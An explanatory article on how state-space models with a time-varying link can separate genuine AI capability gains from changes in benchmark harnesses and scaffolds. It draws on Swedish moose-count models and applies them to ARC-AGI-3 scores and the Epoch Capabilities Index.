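# Separating real AI progress from changes in how benchmarks measure it: state-space models with a time-varying link

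## What a benchmark score measures, and what can change besides the model

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over the years. A score depends on both the model and how it was tested: the prompt, the software around the model, the amount of computing used and the way the answers were marked. When scores rise, the models may have improved, the testing may have changed, or both. State-space models, which ecologists and economists use to track quantities they cannot observe directly, offer a way to estimate the two effects separately.

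In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. But the same model scored 70.3% in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a typical human needs.

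The two runs differed in what information the model could retain. ARC Prize's usual test software, called the Standard harness, is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. With it, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

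A fuller breakdown exists for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
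| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting shifts the score by 45 points in the Standard harness, where "low" oddly does worse than "none", but by only about three points in the adapter. The effect of more thinking depends on whether the software keeps the model's reasoning. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

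The setup can also change which model scores higher. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, about eleven points above GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's results page, Astra is ahead of Fable. Fable's score there is 97.72%, so it presumably comes from an adapter run.

### Terms

*Capability*, written θ (theta), is the unobserved quantity that testers want a score to measure. For ARC-AGI-3 it is something like skill at figuring out unfamiliar games. The *setup* is everything about a test except the questions and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). It includes the prompt, the tools, the scorer and the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It also includes the *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. In ARC-AGI-3 the scaffold is the loop that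 shows the model a frame of the game, carries out its move and controls how much of the history the model sees.

*Elicitation* is the effort people make to get a model to show what it can do, such as trying five prompts and keeping the best, or writing a better scaffold. Some models need more of it than others. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful for people who know how to draw the intelligence out of it, but noted that most users' feedback was negative.

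The *link* is the rule that turns capability into an expected score on a given benchmark under a given setup. With the same weights and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, because the two setups have different links. *Link drift* is a lasting change in the link over time, unlike noise in one run that the next run corrects. It happens, for example, when testers switch to a scaffold that gives the model more help and keep using it.

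A benchmark's testing setup can change even when it is called "standard". In mid-2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a hard cap on the cost of each game. It also pointed to a revised default prompt that now explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. Either change could move the score of an unchanged model.

The last term is the *logit*, the log of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), for a score p between 0 and 1. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of 1 and 88% a logit of 2. The logit stretches the scale near its ends, where a percentage point is harder to gain. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 logits, and going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. A score of 100% has an infinite logit, which reflects how little can be learned from a perfect score about the upper limit of a model's ability. On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, p is a success rate. ARC-AGI-3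 scores measure efficiency, so there the logit is only a convenient way to stretch the scale.

### Two equations

A state-space model has one equation for how a hidden quantity changes and another for how it produces observations. In words: capability now equals capability last time, plus typical growth, plus a surprise; and the score now equals capability, passed through the link, plus noise. In a simple version for benchmark scores, with t for the date of testing and y for the score, this becomes

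θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + μ + ηₜ

logit(yₜ) = θₜ + aₜ + εₜ

Here μ is the average growth per period, ηₜ the surprise and εₜ the noise. The term aₜ reduces the link to a single number, which is higher when the test at time t gives higher scores for the same capability. If aₜ never changes, every lasting rise in scores is a rise in capability. A chart that connects scores from different years without comment assumes that aₜ is constant. Ecologists who count moose can't make the equivalent assumption, because moose are easier to spot in some years than in others, and one of their models lets the corresponding term vary.

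Suppose a score goes from 50% to 73%, a rise of one logit. Capability may have risen by one logit, the test may have become one logit easier, or both may have changed by amounts that add up to one logit. All of these explanations fit the two scores equally well.

### Scores that rise too much, and scores that rise too little

Better scaffolds are the best-documented way for scores to rise without better models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. Larger budgets also raise scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 model, previewed in December 2024, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Fixing a faulty grader can raise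 scores too. If a model solves 80% of the problems but the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers, the published score is 72%, and fixing the grader raises it by eight points.

In practice, the model and the setup often change together. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page led with the 99.9%, and many outlets compared it with the 7.8%. But the July score came from the Standard harness and the September score from the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

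How much of that 92-point rise is due to the model depends on the scale used and the order in which the model and setup are changed. Comparing Sol and Astra in the Standard harness first (7.8% to 62.7%) and then moving Astra to the adapter (62.7% to 99.9%) credits the model with 55 points and the setup with 37. In logits, the same two steps credit the model with 3.0 and the setup with 6.4, so the setup has the larger share. OpenAI also tried similar memory settings on Sol, using the public set of games, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If that is a fair stand-in for changing the setup before the model, the setup's share drops to 25 points, or 1.4 logits. The logit figures need some caution so close to the ceiling, since rounding Astra's 99.95% to 99.9% shifts its logit by 0.7.

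The Sol experiment also shows the opposite error, a setup that hides progress. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders say they were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play 2D puzzle games. They read its attempts and found two causes in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol scored about three times as much and used a sixth of the output tokens.

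OpenAI trains these models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation. A harness that deletes those messages greatly lowers such a model's score, but would not affect the score of a model that never reasoned privately. As developers move to models that reason privately, such a harness makes progress look slower than it is, even if the harness itself never changes.

### What counts as capability

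All of this assumes that there is a quantity θ for the score to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators rarely say what that quantity is. They contrast benchmarks with an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Everyone knows that a good detection algorithm finds the disease when it is present and raises few false alarms, and the choice of metric follows from that. A question in a broad benchmark like MMLU-Pro may require factual recall, language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher total doesn't show which of them improved. Inferring capability from a score therefore requires a stated theory of capability.

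Most evaluators, in their account, use the simplest theory without saying so. Classical test theory, from the early 20th century, treats a score as true ability plus random error that averages out to zero. Item response theory instead estimates ability from which questions a test-taker gets right, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different abilities. Both theories come from testing people, and both treat deviations as noise. Jo and Wilson think this fails for AI models, and for the score φ on question i they write something closer to

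φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s is a shift due to the phrasing of the question, r a shift due to settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, and g a shift due to context such as the system prompt. These shifts are systematic. Running the same test a hundred times under the same setup averages out ε and leaves the others exactly where they were. To get at θ the evaluator has to assume something about them, for instance that the phrasing shifts cancel over all the natural ways of asking a question. Since benchmarks usually contain one phrasing per question, the data seldom allow a check. Jo and Wilson do not recommend one theory over the rest; they want evaluators to state which one they are using.

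In their equation, settings and context distort a capability that exists apart from them. Whether a scaffold also counts as a distortion depends on what "real progress" means, and people use that phrase in at least three ways.

*Fixed-setup capability* is a model's score under one fixed setup. *Current-best capability* is its score under the best setup available at the time. *Eventual-best capability* is the score it would get under the best setup anyone will ever find, within some limit on cost.

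Take Sol's public-set scores again, 13.3% and then 38.3% with the same weights. Someone who cares about fixed-setup capability will say that Sol stands at 13.3%, and that the higher number comes from a different instrument. Someone who cares about eventual-best capability will say that Sol could do at least 38.3% from the day of its release and the test took a while to catch up. They disagree about the right number, but for both of them the better scaffold changed the measurement and not the capability. For current-best capability the better scaffold is progress, because people can now get something out of the model that they could not get before. (Sol is a slightly awkward example, as OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT. The scaffold has to be new to the world, and not just to the benchmark.)

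Each meaning has a drawback. A fixed setup becomes outdated, as the Standard harness did. Current-best capability can improve without any change to the model's weights, and it depends on how hard people tried with each model. Eventual-best capability is probably closest to what people mean by a model's potential, but nobody can observe it, and every score is only a lower bound on it. Starace notes that the evaluation group METR treats its own results this way. Eventual-best capability also needs a rule about what a setup may include, because otherwise a scaffold containing the answers would give every model 100%.

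### Model or model plus scaffold

One reason to measure a model together with its setup is that hardly anyone uses bare weights. OpenAI recommends evaluations that match the settings of its own products, arguing that these best reflect what users get. Another reason is that no setup is neutral, since deleting a model's reasoning after each move is as much a design decision as keeping it.

But a scaffold can contain a good deal of human intelligence. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize tests models without custom scaffolds because it wants to measure the model, not the people who built a system for one task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Custom scaffolds can also make models harder to compare. When OpenAI published its higher scores for Sol, ARC Prize replied that using a single approach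 without provider-specific settings keeps the contest fair, The Decoder reports. In 2025, ARC Prize had made a related complaint that self-reported scores differ too much in prompting and choice of data to compare directly.

The Duke result is strong evidence against task-specific scaffolds but weak evidence against general ones. OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of any game, so there is little reason to worry that they add human intelligence to the model's score. Scores may still not be comparable, especially over time, because the adapters will change with every generation of models. Since September, ARC Prize has reported labeled results from both harnesses, which at least lets readers choose between them.

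Models and scaffolds are also getting harder to separate. In a further test, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to track patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Under the definitions above, the sandbox is part of the setup, but the programs count towards capability because the model's weights produced them during the test. They would have been scaffold if an engineer had written them beforehand.

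## How the moose model estimates a link that varies from year to year

During the first week of the moose hunt, Swedish hunters record how many moose they see and how long they spend looking. According to *Using citizen data in a population model to estimate population size* (Kalén, Andrén and colleagues, 2022), they report about 300,000 sightings from about five million hours of observation a year. That is roughly 0.06 moose per hour. Managers use this rate to judge whether a herd is growing, but Kalén and colleagues consider it unreliable for estimating how many moose there are.

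The sighting rate depends on the number of moose and on how easy they are to see. Ericsson and Wallin (1999), in *Hunter observations as an index of moose Alces alces population parameters*, list vegetation, moose behaviour and hunting methods among the factors that affect the rate. When they compared sighting rates with estimates from aerial surveys, one extra moose per square kilometre went with 0.44 more sightings per hunter day in the county of Västerbotten, but only 0.15 more in Dalarna. Within a single area, the rate was a fair guide to the direction of change. It moved in the same direction as the survey-based estimate in 13 of 16 comparisons, compared with about eight expected by chance.

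*Estimating the unobservable moose* (Wallin and Wallin, 2016) presents a state-space model in which the ease of counting moose, called *countability*, can vary from year to year. Countability is the model's version of the link. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and updates it with the data.

### The equations

Take the females first. Let Nᶠₜ be their number in year t and Hᶠₜ the number that hunters shoot. In outline, the herd develops as

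Nᶠₜ₊₁ = (1 + r)(Nᶠₜ − Hᶠₜ) × exp(ηₜ)

Here r is recruitment, the number of new females per female that survives the hunt. The last factor, the surprise, follows a lognormal distribution. This means its logarithm ηₜ follows a bell curve, so a good year adds a percentage to the herd rather than a fixed number of animals. Males follow the same pattern, except that their recruits also depend on the number of females. The model treats the harvest as known, which is reasonable in Sweden. According to Kalén and colleagues, the harvest statistics there are accurate because hunters pay the county a fee for every moose they shoot.

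The second equation describes the hunters' counts, separately for each sex:

Yᶠₜ ~ Poisson(aₜ Eₜ Nᶠₜ)

Yᵐₜ ~ Poisson(aₜ Eₜ Nᵐₜ)

Eₜ is the effort in hours, and aₜ is countability, the expected number of sightings of any one moose in an hour of looking. In an area with 1,000 moose and 0.06 sightings per hour, countability is 0.00006. The Poisson distribution is the standard one for counts of independent events. Its variance equals its mean, so if the expected count is 400, the standard deviation is 20.

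Countability is also lognormal and varies from year to year around a constant mean. In some years there is also an independent survey of the herd. The model assumes these surveys are unbiased, meaning that any one of them may be too high or too low but they are right on average.

The paper has two misprints that matter for rebuilding the model. The main text gives the average growth factor for females as r, but the appendix gives it as r + 1, which must be right because the surviving females remain in the herd. The survey equation for males uses the number of females instead of the number of males.

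The log of the expected sighting rate is log Nₜ + log aₜ. This has the same form as the simple benchmark equation θₜ + aₜ, with the log of herd size in place of capability, so a single year's counts determine only the sum. In *Accounting for variable detection functions in temporal abundance modeling via transfer learning*, Collins, Schliep and colleagues (2026) similarly note that without recaptures of marked fish, catches cannot determine both the size of a fish population and the chance of catching one of its members. The usual solution is to assume a fixed link, with one value of a for all years. Wallin and Wallin compare their model with a version that makes this assumption.

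### Dividing the variation between herd and link

Sighting rates vary more than counting noise can explain. Some of this variation comes from changes in the herd and some from changes in countability, and a short series of counts contains little information about how much comes from each. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues showed in *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (2015) that even very simple state-space models often get such a division wrong, mostly when measurement error is the larger part. The estimated division therefore depends a good deal on the prior.

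Wallin and Wallin describe the variation with a total, τ (tau), and a share, ω (omega):

standard deviation of the herd's surprises = ωτ

standard deviation of log countability = (1 − ω)τ

If ω is 1, the link is fixed and only the herd varies. If ω is 0, only the link varies, and the herd grows at a constant rate apart from hunting. This form lets an analyst set one prior for the total and another for the share. Choosing a separate prior for each standard deviation also implies a prior for the share, which the analyst usually doesn't notice.

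The idea comes from *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014). Its priors favour a simple base model and give less probability to models further from it, so the data have to support any added complexity. One example is a map of cancer deaths in German districts. A single parameter sets how much of the variation belongs to a smooth regional pattern and how much to differences specific to each district, and the base model has no regional pattern. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (Fuglstad, Hem and colleagues, 2019) later extended this to any number of sources of variation. The analyst arranges the sources in a tree and splits the variation between them branch by branch.

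ω divides the standard deviation, whereas the later framework and the cancer map divide the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. ω therefore usually differs from the herd's share of the variance. At ω = 0.7 that share is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, and at ω = 0.3 it is 16%. The two are equal only when ω is 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Why more counting does not help

Wallin and Wallin prove that a fixed link does more harm when hunters spend more hours counting. Their argument has four steps.

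1. The count in year t has mean aₜEₜNₜ and a variance of the same size. Dividing it by the hours gives a sighting rate with mean aₜNₜ and variance aₜNₜ/Eₜ.
2. As the hours increase, this variance shrinks towards zero. The sighting rate settles at aₜNₜ, the true countability times the true herd.
3. Under a fixed link, the rate should settle at a constant a times the herd. Only one herd size is compatible with that, namely N̂ₜ = aₜNₜ/a. The prior on growth cannot hold the estimate anywhere else, because with enough hours every other herd size makes the observed count vanishingly improbable.
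4. In a comparison of two years the constant a cancels out:

N̂ₜ₊₁/N̂ₜ = (Nₜ₊₁/Nₜ) × (aₜ₊₁/aₜ)

So the estimated growth is the true growth multiplied by the change in countability. If the herd stays the same size but moose become 20% easier to see, the fixed-link model estimates that the herd grew by 20%.

The table shows this for an area where hunters first see 0.06 moose per hour and countability then rises by 20% while the herd stays the same.

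| Hours per year | Expected sightings, before and after | Counting noise in the first year | Size of the jump, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 300 and 360 | 5.8% | 2.3 |
| 50,000 | 3,000 and 3,600 | 1.8% | 7.4 |
| 500,000 | 30,000 and 36,000 | 0.6% | 23 |

An analyst who uses a fixed link might put part of the jump down to chance with 5,000 hours, but with 500,000 hours chance can't explain any of it, and the analyst has to attribute the whole jump to a change in herd size. The estimate is as wrong as before but has a much narrower error margin. Occasional surveys don't fix this, because their precision stays the same while the counts become more precise as the hours increase. In the limit, the surveys can only set the overall level of a.

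If the link can vary, more hours directly improve only the estimate of the product aₜNₜ. The uncertainty about the herd's size shrinks at first, then levels off at a width that depends on how much countability varies and on what the other data contribute.

Ericsson and Wallin cite a rule of thumb that 8,000 to 10,000 hours are enough to detect a 10% change in a local herd with 95% confidence. At 0.06 sightings per hour, 10,000 hours give 600 sightings. A 10% rise adds 60, which is 1.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts. A one-sided test at 95% requires about that much, so the rule seems to account only for counting noise. If countability normally varies by 10 or 20% between years, no number of hours is enough to detect a 10% change in the herd from two years' counts.

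A varying link also makes the counts scatter more than a Poisson distribution allows. If the expected count is 3,000 and countability varies by 20%, the standard deviation of the count is about 600, compared with 55 for Poisson noise alone. But a large scatter could also mean that the analyst has chosen the wrong distribution for the noise. Knape, Jonzén and Sköld (2011), in *On observation distributions for state space models of population survey data*, fitted four noise distributions to aerial counts of red kangaroos and found that the conclusions could differ markedly between them. In their simulations, repeating the counts usually made it possible to find the right distribution. Repeating the moose counts within a season would show how large the counting noise is, but it could not separate herd size from countability, because the herd would be the same and countability much the same in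 every count.

### Results for two Swedish areas

Wallin and Wallin applied the model to two local moose populations in Sweden, using data from 2000 to 2013. They found that population dynamics explain 30 to 50% of the variability in the counts and that countability accounts for most of it. If those percentages are values of ω, the herd's share of the variance is between 16 and 50%. The level of countability differed greatly between the two areas, but its fluctuations were correlated, possibly because of a shared cause such as the weather.

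The paper is inconsistent about Gunnilbo, one of the two areas. The text says ω is mostly above 0.5 and concludes that observation error dominates, but by the paper's definition, repeated in a figure caption, an ω above 0.5 means that the herd dominates. The overall figure of 30 to 50% fits the conclusion but not the stated ω, so the text may have the scale backwards at that point. The split between the herd and observation error in Gunnilbo is uncertain until someone refits the model.

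The choice of link has large consequences for hunting quotas. Wallin and Wallin worked out how many females hunters could shoot from a herd of 500 under each version of the model:

| Aim | Fixed link | Varying link |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the herd above 500 with 90% probability | at most 50 | at most 110 |
| Keep the median herd stable | about 170 | about 170 |
| Keep the herd below 500 | at least 310 | at least 250 |

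With a fixed link, all the changes in countability are treated as changes in herd size, so the herd's growth appears very erratic. A manager who wants to protect the herd then needs a wide safety margin and can allow only 50 kills. When the link is allowed to vary, it accounts for part of the variation, so the herd looks steadier and the same manager can allow more than twice as many kills. The gap between the cautious and aggressive quotas drops from 260 animals to 140.

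Both versions give 170 for a stable median. Countability varies around a constant mean, so its swings largely cancel over the years. Fixing the link therefore barely affects the estimate of average growth here, but it badly distorts the estimate of how much the herd fluctuates. If countability had risen throughout the period, the estimate of average growth would have been wrong too.

The quotas show how much depends on the assumption, but they can't show which version is closer to the truth because nobody knows the true number of moose in these areas. Simulations can show this because the researcher sets the true values. Collins and colleagues simulated fish whose chance of capture depended on environmental conditions. In the scenario with the least unexplained variation, 95% intervals from a model that assumed constant detection contained the true trend only 21% of the time. When they corrected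 for detection, using a relationship learned from marked and recaptured fish, the intervals contained it 90% of the time. The correction relies on the marked fish responding to conditions in a similar way to the fish whose trend is being estimated. In a simulation where conditions had half the assumed effect on detection, the corrected intervals contained the true trend 43% of the time, compared with 49% for the uncorrected ones.

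They then used the method on smallmouth bass in Pennsylvania rivers. The corrected trends were generally more uncertain, and in one stretch of the Susquehanna River the decline after a disease outbreak looked less severe than in the raw catches. This added uncertainty is compatible with the moose results, where a varying link narrowed the range of quotas. A varying link makes it harder to estimate the number of animals or its trend, but it also removes spurious jumps from the estimated dynamics, and the quotas depend heavily on those dynamics.

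### What separates the herd from the link

The counts determine only the product of herd and countability. The moose model can separate them because it has further data and makes further assumptions:

- Surveys fix the level. If a survey finds about 1,000 moose in a year when hunters see 0.06 per hour, countability in that year was about 0.00006. Without an outside estimate of this kind, a herd of 2,000 with half the countability would fit the counts of that year equally well.
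- The counting law and the effort are known. Since the Poisson variance follows from the expected count, the model can work out how much of the scatter is counting noise and assign only the rest to the herd and the link.
- The harvests are known. Hunters remove a recorded number of animals from a herd of unknown size, and the effect on later counts depends on how large the herd is.
- Both sexes share one aₜ. A year of good visibility raises the counts of males and females by the same percentage, so the ratio between them is free of countability.
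- The link has a constant mean. A rise in sightings that persists for many years is therefore more likely to come from the herd than from countability.

The known harvests and the shared aₜ are most useful together. If hunters take 100 males from a herd of 500 males and 500 females, the ratio of males to females falls from 1 to 0.8 before any calves arrive. In a herd ten times as large, the same harvest would lower the ratio only to 0.98. The change in the ratio contains information about the absolute size of the herd, even though countability cancels out of the ratio. This information is weak when the counts are noisy, and new calves weaken it further, but it accumulates over the years.

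There is decent support for assuming that males and females share the same countability. Ericsson and Wallin argue that unequal sightability affects ratios between kinds of animals less than it affects density. But the assumption isn't exactly true. They also point out that groups are easier to spot than single animals, which may be why hunters' counts gave more calves per female than radio-collared moose did. If females are always 10% easier to see than males, the estimated sex ratio will be off by a constant factor, but its relative changes from year to year will be unaffected. A difference that changes over time is more harmful, because it would appear in the estimates as a change in the herd.

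The count equation also assumes that sightings are proportional to the number of moose. *Calibrating Minimum Counts and Catch-per-Unit-Effort as Indices of Moose Population Trend* (DeCesare, Newby and colleagues, 2016) compared a related index in Montana, the number of moose killed per day of hunting, with aerial counts. Most districts showed no clear relationship. In the six districts with at least a loose correlation, kills per day rose on average with the count raised to the power of 0.39. At that exponent, halving the herd lowers the index by only 24%. If sightings responded the same way, the part of the decline missing from the counts would show up in the moose model as higher countability every time the herd shrank.

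Sightings may track moose density better than kills do, since hunters in Montana need a rare licence and can be choosy about which animal to shoot. Ericsson and Wallin found that the sighting rate also levelled off, but only above about one moose per square kilometre. Kalén and colleagues put the Swedish average after the hunt at 0.61 moose per square kilometre in 2020.

### Fluctuation and steady drift

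In the moose model, countability varies for unstated reasons, but researchers can sometimes measure the reason. Researchers count ringed seals in the northern Baltic from aircraft in April, when the seals lie on the ice while they moult. Analysts used to assume that the same proportion of seals was on the ice every year, until some recent counts came out extremely high. *Integrated population model reveals human and environment driven changes* (Ersalman, Kunnasranta and colleagues, 2024) combines the counts with ice maps, hunting records and data on age and reproduction. The results support the idea that a greater share of the seals lies on the ice when there is less of it, which inflates the counts in mild years. The paper estimates that the population is growing by 3 to 6% a year.

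If a model ties the link to a measured cause, the link's expected value can change with that cause. For example, if mild winters become more common, the expected share of visible seals rises. The moose model has no term for a measured cause, so it suits a link that fluctuates around a constant average but not one that drifts.

Wallin and Wallin found no significant time trend in aₜ, which fits their assumption. But 14 years of data can only rule out a fairly strong trend. If countability varies by 20% from year to year, a trend has to reach about 3% a year to be statistically significant, even if each year's countability is known exactly. At just under that rate, moose could have become more than 40% easier to count between 2000 and 2013 without a significant result. The constant mean in the prior makes a trend even harder to detect, because it pulls the estimates of aₜ towards the same average.

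Steady changes in countability are quite plausible. DeCesare and colleagues had no evidence of one in Montana, but they note that ageing forests and reduced logging could gradually have changed the share of moose that aerial surveys detect. Their trend estimates depend on this not having happened. In fisheries, gear that improves every year has a similar effect on catches. If the model holds the link's mean constant, a slow improvement in counting looks like a slowly growing herd, and only repeated surveys of the herd itself, or some other measurement that doesn't share the drift, can correct the estimate.

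## Capability indices that assume the link stays constant

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of each model's capability. People use it to judge how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has changed. Like the fixed-link version of the moose model, it assumes that the link between capability and score on a given benchmark is the same every year. If testers get better at drawing out what models can do, the ECI counts the higher scores as progress in the models.

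### How the index joins benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, and some for only a few months. Early models all score near 0% and later ones near 100%, and scores at either end reveal little about which model is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which puts all models and benchmarks on one scale:

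score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ reverses the logit, turning any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are closer to equally hard. A model one unit above the difficulty is expected to score 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3. Item response theory uses a very similar formula for individual questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

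The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The paper gives WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to Epoch AI. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, these choices don't affect whether one year's progress was faster than another's.

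Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1. On the old one, an early model scores 50% and a middle model scores 88%, so the middle model is two units higher. On the new one, the middle model scores 12% and a late model scores 50%, a difference of another two units. The late model is therefore four units above the early one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. This calculation works only if the middle model showed the same capability on both benchmarks. If it was tested on the new one with a worse scaffold, the calculation overstates the late model's lead over it, unless the late model's performance was reduced by the same amount.

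Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models would have been poorly connected to the rest. The index had grown to 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and to 59 benchmarks and 264 models by September.

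### Where the constant link enters

The difficulty and slope of a benchmark have no date attached. To see what happens if the link does drift, add back the term aₜ for the setups in use at time t, now measured in units of capability. The true relationship is then

logit(score) = α_b(C_m + aₜ − D_b)

If a model is tested only soon after its release, C_m and aₜ always appear as a sum, and the ECI treats that sum as the model's capability. For example, if two equally capable models are released two years apart and setups improve by half a unit in between, the first scores 50% and the second 62% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The ECI then estimates the second model's capability as half a unit higher, and its formula fits both scores perfectly. Adding more benchmarks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

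A change that affects one benchmark matters much less than one that affects them all. OpenAI's two harness settings raised Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 1.4 logits. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that equals 0.47 units of capability, or ten months of progress at the average rate Ho and colleagues found. If the change affected one of a model's seven benchmarks, it would raise the model's estimated capability by only about 0.07 units, and it would be noticeable because newer models would do better on that benchmark than the formula predicted. If all seven improved by the same amount, the estimate would rise by the full 0.47 units, and no benchmark would stand out from the others.

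When a new benchmark appears, its makers usually run a few older models on it, using the setups current at the time. The gap between old and new models on that benchmark is free of drift as long as the setup helps them all equally. These scores contain some information about aₜ, but the ECI has no term for aₜ, so the fit averages these gaps with the conflicting ones that include drift.

How much setups vary depends on where the scores come from. Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Ho and colleagues describe the setups for Epoch's own tests as consistent, though Epoch has since changed its setup for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Ho and colleagues left out the many specialised agents built for SWE-bench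 Verified, which removes the most extreme cases but does not account for general improvements in scaffolds.

Epoch acknowledges that developers may report only their most flattering results. In the current index, this probably makes growth look slower, which is the opposite of drift's effect. Nearly all the benchmarks with developer-reported scores are old ones, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, so selective reporting would mostly inflate the estimated capability of early models.

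When Epoch revised FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with many faulty problems, it gave the new version its own difficulty and slope. It could do the same whenever a leaderboard changes its harness, if enough models had scores from before and after the change. Ho and colleagues warn that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of compute, and they call for better infrastructure to make scores comparable.

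### Taking the highest score

Epoch often has several scores for the same model on the same benchmark, for instance from different levels of reasoning effort or from different companies that host the model. Epoch AI explains that it uses the highest to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities. This is sensible, since GPT-6 Astra's low-effort score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, for example, is a poor guide to what the model can do. The rule is close to the idea of current-best capability, and it also suits people who care about eventual-best capability, for which the highest score is the tightest lower bound.

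But a score can also be high by luck. Suppose a model performs equally well in every setting, and its scores differ only through independent noise that follows a bell curve. The more scores there are, the further the highest one tends to lie above the true value:

| Number of scores | Expected excess of the highest, in standard deviations | Excess if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points |
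|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |

If every model had four scores per benchmark, they would all get a similar bonus and the trend would hardly change. The trend is biased only if newer models have more scores. That seems likely, since chatbots in 2023 typically had no effort setting and GPT-6 Astra has six. But going from one score to six adds only 2.5 points in this example, which is less than a point a year over three years. Noise that the scores share, such as an unlucky selection of questions, adds nothing to the bonus because it moves all the scores together.

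The effect is larger when the settings really differ in how well they work. Astra's best score in the Standard harness is 18 points above the average of its six scores there. Developers who try more settings tend to find a better one, so aₜ can rise as they add settings even if no individual setting improves.

Epoch also picks the highest score separately for each benchmark. A model's estimated capability may therefore combine a mathematics score at maximum effort with a coding score at medium effort, even though no single configuration achieves both.

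### Growth of 0.55 units a year

Ho and colleagues measured growth among models that set a new record at release. The record rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at high effort (2.65).

Dropping benchmarks at random hardly changes the result, with a median of 0.54 units a year over 100 tries. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to 0.42. Other checks used different anchors, a different curve, and a test for whether developers were gaming the benchmarks. All these checks keep the link constant, so their results would be much the same if it had drifted.

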